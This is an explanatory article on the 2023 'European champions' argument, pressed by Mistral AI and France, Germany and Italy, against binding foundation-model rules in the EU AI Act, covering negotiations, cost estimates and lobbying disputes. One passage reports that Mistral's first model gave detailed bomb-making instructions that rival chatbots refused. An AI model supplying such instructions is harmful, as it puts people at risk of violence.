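# The European champions argument against strict foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

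## What the AI Act was going to require of foundation models in 2023

The European champions argument is the claim that strict EU rules on the largest AI models would cripple the few European companies that build them and leave the market to the leading American companies. In the second half of 2023, during the last months of negotiation over the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the French start-up Mistral AI and the governments of France, Germany and Italy used it to oppose binding duties on foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can use as the base for many different applications. The best known at the time was GPT-4, one of the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The strictest version of the duties never became law, and the drafts changed several times between June and December, so it matters which draft a given complaint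 was about.

### A law built around uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI by the risk of its use. It would ban a handful of uses and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as recruitment. Chatbots would have light transparency duties and spam filters would have none, according to *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, a report in the law journal eucrim. The Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5 to 15% of all AI applications. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, it gave that figure to answer critics who thought it was overregulating a young market.

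Almost all of these duties fell on the company that sold the finished system, much as product-safety law holds manufacturers responsible for their products. A company that supplied a model as a component only had to cooperate. The Commission had in mind models trained for one task, such as sorting images, and assumed that a firm building a high-risk product would get the information it needed from its suppliers.

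A foundation model doesn't fit this scheme because it has no single intended use to classify. The same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. Under the 2021 text, the seller of the ranking tool would have been responsible for nearly everything, including flaws in training data it had never seen, while the model's developer would have been responsible for almost nothing. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, traced the mismatch to the Act's roots in product liability law, where a product has "a single, well-defined purpose".

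National governments noticed the gap before the public did. They negotiate in the Council of the EU, whose presidency rotates every six months. In 2021, the Slovenian presidency left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose. In 2022, the French presidency was the first to add duties for general-purpose AI with possible high-risk uses, although France later opposed strict rules for foundation models. The Czech presidency brought the governments to a common position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out. That position still tied the duties to high-risk uses and left the details to a later Commission act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that a developer could also escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use. By January 2023, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users.

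### The Parliament's list

The European Parliament worked more slowly and so had half a year to take ChatGPT in. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary. A new Article 28b, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), brought the term "foundation model" into the Act and put duties directly on the developer, whatever anyone later did with the model. Before release, the developer had to:

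- identify the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, reduce them throughout development (with independent experts, for example), and document whatever risks it could not remove;
- use only datasets under proper governance, which meant checking that the sources were suitable and looking for bias;
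- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and check them through extensive testing and evaluations with independent experts;
- apply technical standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and build the model so that its consumption could go on record;
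- write extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions for downstream companies, the firms that build products on someone else's model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system to ensure and document all of this;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know they were dealing with AI. They would have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material in their training data.

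Article 28b had no size threshold, so a start-up's first release would have faced the same duties as GPT-4. The Parliament had exempted many AI components released under open-source licences, but the article expressly covered open-source foundation models. Many of the duties were also vague. In June 2023 nobody could have told a developer what an appropriate level of interpretability was, or how to show that a language model posed no avoidable risk to the rule of law. Bruegel welcomed the duties as a step forward but found them short on detail, heavily dependent on standards and guidelines that did not yet exist, and possibly "excessively burdensome". European executives attacked the text in an open letter before the end of June.

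### Two small companies

Mistral AI was about two months old when the Parliament voted. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023, and its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. In June it raised €105 million, before it had released a model.

Aleph Alpha, founded in 2019 and based in Heidelberg, sold language models mainly to companies and public authorities. In early November 2023 it announced $500 million in funding commitments.

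These sums were large for European start-ups but small for the foundation-model business. Press reports put Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI at $10 billion, roughly ninety times Mistral's first round. Google's parent company had revenue of about $283 billion in 2022. In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, an analysis from the law firm Taylor Wessing, Kohn and van Neerven (2023) judged the American firms far ahead in money, computing resources, data and talent, but thought the Europeans were gaining ground.

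### How the tiers came about

The Parliament and the Council must agree on a single text for an EU law of this kind. They negotiate it in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. Politicians meet every few weeks to settle contested points, and officials hold technical meetings in between to prepare the drafting. The country holding the Council presidency negotiates for all the governments, but it needs a mandate from their ambassadors in Brussels for what it offers. If several large governments change their minds, the presidency can offer very little.

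The Parliament wanted rules for every foundation model, while the Council wanted them only where high-risk uses were involved. Negotiators held their first political meeting on 14 June 2023, straight after the Parliament's vote, and settled mostly the easier chapters at the meetings of 18 July and 2–3 October. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of the year, suggested a way to reconcile the two positions in a note sent to the ambassadors on 17 October to prepare the next round. The meeting dates also come from that note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

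The proposal was a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement from a European industry network, describes how it would have worked:

- All foundation models would carry transparency duties. Developers would document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
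- "Very capable" foundation models would also face red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The amount of computation used in training would decide which models counted, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer).
- Certain general-purpose systems in wide use would form a tier of their own, defined by their number of registered business or retail users.

The presidency suggested that levies on the very capable models and the widely used systems could pay for extra staff at a new AI Office, which would supervise both.

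Bruegel had already proposed imposing the full duties only on "systemically important" models, because their makers could better afford compliance and a small firm's mistakes would do less damage. It warned that applying the full list to everyone would consolidate the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bruegel used this worry, which is central to the champions argument, to support tiered rules.

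At the trilogue of 24 October the negotiators seemed to agree on an outline, but the governments had not yet given a mandate for it. Kohn and van Neerven describe the outcome as a concession by the Parliament, which gave up its plan for uniform rules. They expected the stricter duties to fall mainly on leading providers, most of them outside Europe. In its note, the presidency had offered only "potential landing zones" without any legal wording, and had asked the governments for early feedback on them.

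Aleph Alpha's position that same day was less hostile to regulation than its later reputation suggests. It co-signed the European AI Forum statement, which accepted tiers in principle but objected to Spain's use of training computation to separate them, because the signatories saw no connection between computation and risk. They also complained about bureaucracy and costs. Their counter-proposal required documentation and internal red-teaming from every developer. For closed models, it added external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. Developers who published their models and the accompanying risk documentation would face no further requirements.

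On 5 November the presidency circulated a draft. All developers would have to supply technical documentation and proof that they complied with copyright law. Those with the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The most contentious point was who would define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the thresholds discussed during the trilogue ran from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. This 100,000-fold range gave small developers good reason to care where the threshold was set.

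### From deadlock to deal

The outline collapsed four days later, on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models in the Act at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, where national officials examine draft laws. On 10 November the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting with the Council because they saw nothing left to discuss, two hours before its scheduled end by Kohn and van Neerven's account. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported the following week that France and Germany had led the opposition and had argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral.

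Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss on the file, told the IAPP that as they left the room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. A few days later he was back to even odds. The dispute put the whole law at risk because Spain's presidency ended in December and the Parliament faced elections in June 2024. Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at around February. This gave a strong bargaining position to any government willing, or able to appear willing, to let the Act fail.

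In a joint document on 18 November, the three governments asked for codes of conduct instead of rules in the law, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. The Commission responded a day later with a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties. Its text also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which has remained in use since.

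The Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if it came with some basic duties and if models posing systemic risks faced binding rules on testing and cybersecurity. At a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, and the meeting ended without progress.

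Yet the compromise that the presidency sent to the ambassadors the next day contained binding duties. This draft, the 28 November version of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), would have presumed that a model had the highest capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, the top of the range under discussion. It also treated 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a separate sign of systemic importance. Developers of models below these thresholds would still have had to evaluate and document their models, respect copyright, summarise their training data and mark synthetic output. But the draft limited the Parliament's general duty to find and reduce risks to models above the thresholds, and it dropped the requirements to have a quality management system and save energy. For a company of Mistral's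 size, these rules were already much lighter than the June list.

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December, and its first sitting lasted 22 hours. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the question of foundation models in that sitting but were still disputing police use of biometric identification when they stopped on Thursday afternoon. They met again on the morning of Friday 8 December and reached a provisional agreement on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

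## The argument step by step, with the replies

The case against the Parliament's list is spread across several texts. The fullest early version is *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an open letter that European executives sent to the EU institutions in June, after the Parliament's vote. All three founders of Mistral signed it. That autumn Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, added an argument about what kind of thing a foundation model is. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed different rules based on this case.

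The argument is that compliance would cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. Some small developers would leave Europe or lose their investors, and the leading American companies would gain. Europe would then depend on foreign models for its economy and its culture. On this view, these losses would achieve nothing, because the danger lies in how people use models, which the Act already regulated. The claims about cost, exit and dependence build on one another, but the claim about uses could be true even if compliance cost nothing.

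### Cost

The signatories of the open letter expected "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for companies that develop or use foundation models. The argument is that much of the compliance cost is fixed, because a developer has to write the documentation and set up the quality management system however many customers it has. A hypothetical compliance bill of €1 million would be 1% of a €100 million budget but 0.01% of a €10 billion one.

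Nobody ever had to comply with the Parliament's Article 28b, so there are no actual compliance costs to examine. The closest substitute is an estimate in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that favoured binding, tiered rules. It estimated the cost of three items for each model: internal evaluations by five extra staff over at least three months, an external evaluation, and the documentation and quality management system. It then compared the total with the investment needed to build the model.

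| Computation used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these costs negligible. But its figures also support the point about fixed costs, because the investment grows 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of compliance less than doubles.

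The estimate probably also understates the burden on small firms. It assumes that every developer buys its chips instead of renting them and spends €41 million a year on staff, a number derived from half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Without those salaries, the share for the smallest model rises from 1.34% to about 4%. Other assumptions overstate the burden, such as the memo's use of San Francisco salaries for compliance staff, which it puts at two to three times European levels.

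The three items total €824,000 for the smallest model, about 0.8% of the €105 million that Mistral raised in June 2023. Mistral could still have afforded three times that amount, though some of the cost would have recurred with every new model. Time may have been the bigger problem, because Mistral released its first model about half a year after its founding, and The Future Society allowed three months for the internal evaluations alone. The memo also doesn't estimate the cost of liability, or of the risk that a regulator would read "appropriate levels" of interpretability more strictly than the developer had. It acknowledges that any estimate is rough without technical standards.

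Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, assessed possible transparency duties one by one and judged that most would cost a developer very little, because a company already knows such things as how much computation it used and what its licence terms are. It expected somewhat higher costs for describing the data sources, summarising the data and explaining how the developer had dealt with risks. The researchers left the cost of legal staff out of their estimates and could not confidently price the heavier duties they proposed for high-impact models. They also asked developers who complained about costs to name the especially onerous items, which was a fair request because the open letter contains no figures.

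Two other figures turn up often in this debate, but neither is about foundation models. The first is €400,000, which Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gave as the most a small or mid-sized company would pay to deploy one high-risk system. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had co-written the underlying study for the Commission, objected that the study had instead estimated the cost of a new quality management system, at €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. Only providers of high-risk systems would need a quality management system, and only those without one already would pay the full amount.

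The second figure, 17% of AI investment, comes from the same study, as DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* explains. The study costed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no rules for foundation models. In November 2023, 33 industry associations drew on it again in a joint statement, DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which quoted a compliance cost of "well over €300,000" for a company of 50 people selling one product with AI in it. The statement also urged negotiators not to regulate Europe's foundation-model companies "out of existence before they get a chance to scale", so a reader could easily mistake the product's compliance cost for the cost of foundation-model rules.

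The cost claim is therefore right about the direction of the effect but weak on its size. It was strongest against the June 2023 list, which set the same requirements for every provider. Even Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), which argued for binding rules, conceded that independent open-source developers could not possibly have met those requirements.

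The obvious reply is a tiered system that spares small developers the heavy duties. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed one in which about 10 providers of cutting-edge models would have faced every requirement, and more than 400 providers of generative AI systems only a few. A later memo from The Future Society listed six companies that had trained a model with 10^24 FLOP or more, all of them American or Chinese. A threshold at that level would have left Mistral and Aleph Alpha in the lower tier for the time being.

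A European champion hopes to leave the lower tier, but by the time it does, it will be spending so much on each model that compliance is a small part of the total cost.

Mensch later played down the burden. In March 2025, he said that the EU's rules were "in a workable state" and that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). According to an automated summary of an undated podcast on Tubegraph, he called the burden manageable for Mistral, which already evaluated and documented its models, but objected that rules on technology favour companies with "an army of lawyers". Both remarks concern the lighter rules that the EU eventually adopted, so they don't show that Mistral could have easily complied with the June list.

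### Entrenchment

The next claim is that such costs would change which companies succeed. The signatories of the open letter predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and that investors would pull their money out of European foundation models.

Moving abroad would not have helped a company much, because the draft covered anyone who put a model on the EU market, wherever they were based. OpenAI would have had to meet the same duties to sell in Germany. But those duties could still have been harder on a start-up that sold mainly to Europeans, because an American company could delay its European launch and earn money at home in the meantime.

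Some evidence suggests that an EU digital law can strengthen large American companies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the sites cut their use of these vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%. The economists traced the increase mainly to vendors that use personal data, and to the growing relative shares of companies owned by Facebook and Google. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

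This supports the champions argument. A law that applies to everyone can still help the largest suppliers, because nervous customers drop the suppliers they know least. A bank choosing between GPT-4 and a model from a six-month-old start-up might well have reacted the same way.

The two cases differ in other ways, though. A website can remove a minor advertising tool in an afternoon and not replace it, whereas a company that has built its product on a foundation model has to find another one. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which many vendors depended on, while Article 28b mostly required testing and paperwork. Most importantly, the GDPR did not reserve its main duties for Facebook and Google. The study therefore supports concern about flat rules like the June list, but it is much less relevant to rules that put the heaviest duties on the leaders.

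Bruegel's worry about consolidation also concerned flat rules, and it added that other companies might struggle to catch up even without new regulation. It wanted small developers to keep some duties, because a small firm's model can end up in a high-risk product. They would still have had to identify risks, test their models and document them, but less rigorously.

At least one leading American company did not welcome the strict rules that were said to favour it. In a paper on the tiered approach, Google (2023) argued that any additional tier should depend on a model's measured performance, not on computation or the number of users, and that voluntary codes should settle the details. This doesn't refute the claim that strict rules favoured the American leaders, since a company can dislike a rule that would hurt its rivals even more. But Google and Mistral were both resisting the proposed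 tiers in 2023.

By 2026 the roles had changed, and Mistral was accusing American companies of wanting regulation. In June Mensch complained that OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for rules simply to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In mid-September, as calls to slow down and regulate AI multiplied in the United States, Mistral accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Two weeks later Mensch told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, 2026). The same article reports that Mistral had no plans to slow its own development. Mensch called the American lead "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to narrow it considerably.

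If the lead really is small, the leaders have more reason to want protection, which makes the accusation more plausible. But Mensch was also raising money to train larger models, which gave him a reason to say the gap could be closed. Constantin also notes that, the day before the interview, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model because it failed the company's own safety standards. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would hardly have done that. In any case, a rule can serve a competitor's interests and still be a good rule, and Mistral's objections also served its own interests.

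### Sovereignty

Dependence on foreign models is the harm that gives the argument its political force. The open letter compares generative AI to the internet and the silicon chip, and predicts a "decisive competitive advantage" for states with the most powerful language models. It also predicts that these models will replace search engines and become people's everyday assistants, and so shape Europe's culture as well as its economy. The three governments likewise wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

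Being European was also a selling point for Mistral. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch predicted that many European customers would not want to rely on American providers. "There is a geographical stake here that we are willing to exploit," he said.

One can accept all of this and still support the duties. Wanting European models is a reason to avoid rules that would prevent them, but whether these rules would have done so depends entirely on the claims about cost and entrenchment. Judging by DigitalEurope's own figures, Europe's difficulties seem to have had other causes. In 2023, before any company had to comply with the Act, only 8% of European companies used AI, and barely 3% of the world's AI start-ups valued at over $1 billion came from the EU. When Mensch listed Europe's major challenges in 2025, he named its fragmented market and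 how ambitious European companies were about integrating AI.

Concern for sovereignty can also be a reason to regulate models. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, pointed out that the few developers of general-purpose AI were not based in Europe. Without duties on those developers, European companies building on their models would depend entirely on the developers' good faith.

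### Regulating uses instead of models

Mensch's argument for regulating the uses of models rather than the models themselves is the only part of the case that would apply equally to a company of OpenAI's size. In October 2023 he told Sifted that Mistral's models were "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write ordinary software or malware. He developed the comparison in a November statement reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison 2023). He argued that we don't regulate the programming language C, even though someone might write malware in it. Instead, we ban the malware and make networks more secure. In his view, language models were just a more abstract way to program a computer, and "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

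The three governments made the same point when they wrote that the risks lie in the application of AI rather than in the technology. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

A model's maker, like a compiler's, cannot foresee every use, but the comparison fails because a model supplies content of its own. A C compiler only translates what the programmer has written, whereas a language model's training determines the content it supplies. According to Sifted, Mistral's first model would give detailed instructions for building a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to do. Mensch said this was "not a mistake". He thought it best to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer, and he accepted that companies like Mistral should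 give developers the tools for that. Even so, Mistral had decided whether the model would refuse such a request by default.

Some faults are also hard to repair later. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* gives the example of biased training data, which makes a model's output more discriminatory whatever the company using it does. An experts' letter quoted in Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* makes the stronger claim that it isn't technically feasible to correct a model's underlying flaws once someone is adapting it to an application. This claim is truer of closed models, which customers can only reach through the developer's servers. Mistral published its first model for anyone to download and modify, and Mensch presented this openness as a reason to trust it. But even a company with full access to a model can't inspect training data the developer has kept private.

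If the law exempts the developer, the burden moves to downstream companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance checked which requirements for high-risk systems a small company could meet if it rented its model from someone else. It concluded that such a company would have no access to the training data and could not write complete technical documentation, build in accuracy and robustness, or guarantee that the developer had managed risks properly.

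Shortly before the final trilogue, the alliance welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop foundation models, but wanted to require independent assessment of the large, dominant providers. It set out this position in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, which proposed identifying those providers by computing power, end users and business users. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) quotes the alliance's demand that compliance happen "at the source". The alliance later welcomed the December deal, noting in *The EU agrees on rules to support the uptake of trustworthy AI* that the stricter rules probably covered only three companies, all American.

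This is a problem for the champions argument, because the alliance also spoke for European companies, and far more firms build on models than train them. The German AI Association (2023), with more than 400 member companies, represented both kinds. It sided with the three governments and rejected tiers based on computation, but warned that poorly documented models would leave downstream companies with legal risks they could not manage. Customers might then turn to developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs. In that case, too little regulation of models would strengthen the American leaders.

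### What the three governments proposed instead

The governments of Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. In this non-paper, an informal position paper used in EU negotiations, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The mandatory part was the model card, a document that every developer of a foundation model would publish to describe what the model does and where its limits are. The governments suggested including the number of parameters (the adjustable values learned in training), the intended use, the results of any studies on bias, and security tests by red teams. The content would follow the industry's best practices.

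The rest was tentative. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would be able to report breaches of the codes to this body, which should make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them, after further analysis and an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct this. The governments did not say how long that period would be. Only breaches of transparency would count, so a developer could release a dangerous model without risking sanctions if it described the danger accurately on the card.

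Open Future called mandatory self-regulation an oxymoron. The Future of Life Institute objected that model cards were already common in the industry and that they record a developer's own opinion of its product, with no outside check. Jascha Bareis wrote in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the plan shifted all compliance and liability costs to downstream users. That overstates the problem, because a decent model card would have given those users some of the information they lacked.

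The non-paper proposed weaker rules than even the signatories of the open letter had said they would accept. They had described a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release as "requirements that must be enforced", and had asked for an expert EU regulator to apply them. The non-paper did not include a general duty to test models for safety or provide for enforcement from the start.

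The argument's strangest feature is its rejection of tiers. A tiered system would have put the heavy duties on OpenAI and Google and left Mistral and Aleph Alpha mostly alone, at least at first. Stanford CRFM quotes Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, who favoured tiers because they would let competitors to the major AI companies emerge "without onerous restrictions". The three governments stated their opposition to tiers in one sentence and did not explain it.

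The Decoder, drawing on Reuters, reported a reason in *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Under an earlier idea, a code of conduct would have bound only the major providers, most of them American. The governments feared that customers would then trust the smaller European providers less and buy from them less often. The GDPR study makes this fear more reasonable, since websites under legal pressure did stay with the biggest vendors.

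But this fear undermines the argument about cost. If customers prefer a supplier that has met strict requirements, meeting them is partly an investment in sales, as The Future Society argued. The simplest remedy would have been to let small developers opt into the stricter tier and advertise it. Under the governments' plan, every company would have had the same credential, a model card it wrote about its own product.

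## Who pressed the argument, and the dispute over lobbying

Cédric O was the best-connected advocate of the argument. He was a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's party, En Marche, according to a biography from the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre. He advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017, and was France's digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023, less than a year after leaving government, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral. He also advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of a parliamentary inquiry, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

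### A change of position?

As a minister, O had seemed to support strict rules. "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," he told a tech conference in New York in 2022, adding that he would accept it even if Europe and the United States ended up with different frameworks. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, discussed that remark alongside his later work for Mistral. In 2023 O wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Byte by byte*).

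In June 2023 O organised the executives' open letter with René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the venture fund La Famiglia. Mistral's three founding executives signed for the company, but O signed only as a former minister, which was accurate but left out his shares in Mistral, which stood to gain from lighter rules.

The inquiry questioned O under oath in May 2026. Its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted during the talks and remarked that people speak differently for a state than for a company. O replied that his views had not changed at all and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He said the rules he objected to had appeared only in September 2023.

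Part of this answer is sound, since someone can want more regulation of technology and still oppose rules on models. O told the inquiry that he would accept very strong duties on AI in risky fields, or on companies with enough users to shape a market. He also regretted the delay to the Act's high-risk rules, which would affect his new company, a maker of educational AI for children. And he was still minister for most of the French Council presidency of 2022, which proposed narrower duties than the Parliament did.

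O's dates are less convincing. The Parliament adopted its duties for all foundation models in June 2023, and by the end of that month O was organising a letter against them. The idea of sorting models by training computation, which he criticised at length in the hearing, reached the governments later, in the autumn.

### What the transparency authority allowed

For three years after leaving office, French ministers must clear any paid work in a company with the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP). O first applied in 2022, when he wanted to set up a consulting company. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved the plan on several conditions:

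- Until 20 May 2025, O could not lobby or work for the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs.
- He could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former ministerial staff still in public posts, until three years after they had stopped working together.
- He could not work for or buy into a company if, as a minister in the previous three years, he had supervised it, dealt with its contracts or advised on decisions about it.

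HATVP only suggested that O consult it before taking on other digital companies as clients or buying their shares. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore overstated the restriction when it said HATVP had forbidden him to own shares in tech companies. Mistral didn't exist while O was a minister, so he could not have supervised it or advised on its subsidies.

HATVP did apply the rule to an older company. In November 2022 it refused to let O join the board of Atos, a French IT group. His office had advised on state subsidies to Atos for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services. In *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), HATVP found a substantial risk that he would commit a criminal offence by joining.

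O held his Mistral shares through his consulting company, Nopeunteo. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the shares had "reportedly" earned him €23 million, presumably the stake's value on paper. The French state also had a financial interest in Mistral, as well as a political one, when it opposed the rules. Its investment bank, Bpifrance, took part in the company's first two funding rounds without disclosing how much it invested, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

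The limits on O's contacts raise harder questions than the shares do. They covered the economy ministry, where O had served under Bruno Le Maire, who was still minister in 2023. But they did not cover the EU institutions, and that summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. The ruling also did not mention the president, to whom O was known to be close.

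The French government also sought O's advice. In September 2023 it set up a committee on generative AI whose members included O, Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta. Serving on the committee isn't obviously the kind of lobbying that HATVP had banned, since the government had invited him. But it gave O, a Mistral shareholder, a formal way to advise ministers he was not allowed to lobby.

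On 7 November 2023, HATVP restated the limits when it let O join the board of Artefact, a digital consultancy, provided that he did not use the position to approach his former colleagues or ministries (*Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023)). Two days later, France, Germany and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models. The timing proves nothing about O's conduct, but the restrictions were clearly in force when the French position mattered most. HATVP set similar conditions in its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024), which cleared his education company.

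HATVP did look into whether O had kept to the limits. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported in June of that year that the authority had confirmed opening a file. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026) shows that the issue came up again in February 2026, when a National Assembly committee questioned HATVP's president, Jean Maïa, about his reappointment. The committee's rapporteur, Philippe Latombe, raised press reports of rulings that might seem too permissive and described O's career without naming him. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether HATVP could enforce the conditions it sets, and said that a new inspection plan was meant to help. He did not say that O had broken any condition.

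### What the watchdogs found

Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from three campaign groups: Corporate Europe Observatory, Germany's LobbyControl and France's Observatoire des multinationales. All three want tighter control of lobbying. The French group is also a news outlet and says one of its purposes is to take part in public debate. These aims may influence the groups' conclusions, but much of their evidence consists of official records that others can check.

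For *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings that Commission officials and members of the Parliament had declared. It also used freedom-of-information requests to get minutes from the Commission and company position papers from the Swedish government. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI in 2023 by the time of the count. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes.

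That is the source of the 86% figure in the group's December 2023 statement. In March 2024 the three groups put the industry share for 2023 at 78% in a joint statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), but they gave no count or method. The most likely explanation is that the first count stopped before the end of the year. If officials held about 30 more meetings by the end of December, half of them with industry, the share would fall from 86% to 78%. A change in what counted as a meeting on AI could also explain the drop.

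Either figure shows that companies had far more access than their critics, but not how much that access achieved. Companies also accounted for two-thirds (185 of 277) of the meetings on AI that members of the Parliament declared in 2023. Most of these meetings took place before the June vote, in which the Parliament adopted stricter rules than any other institution. Corporate Europe Observatory still sees that vote as a success for lobbyists, because the Parliament's lead negotiators had suggested in March that systems like ChatGPT should count as high-risk by default, and the final text dropped the idea.

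Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg, where he met the whole government. LobbyControl obtained lobby papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models. The German government later took the same position.

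The match is suggestive, but Germany could have picked up the argument elsewhere. According to Commission minutes, Microsoft had asked in March 2023 for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT. Mistral did not yet exist. The German economy ministry also had its own reasons. An internal memo from April 2023, before the meetings that LobbyControl counted, recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage.

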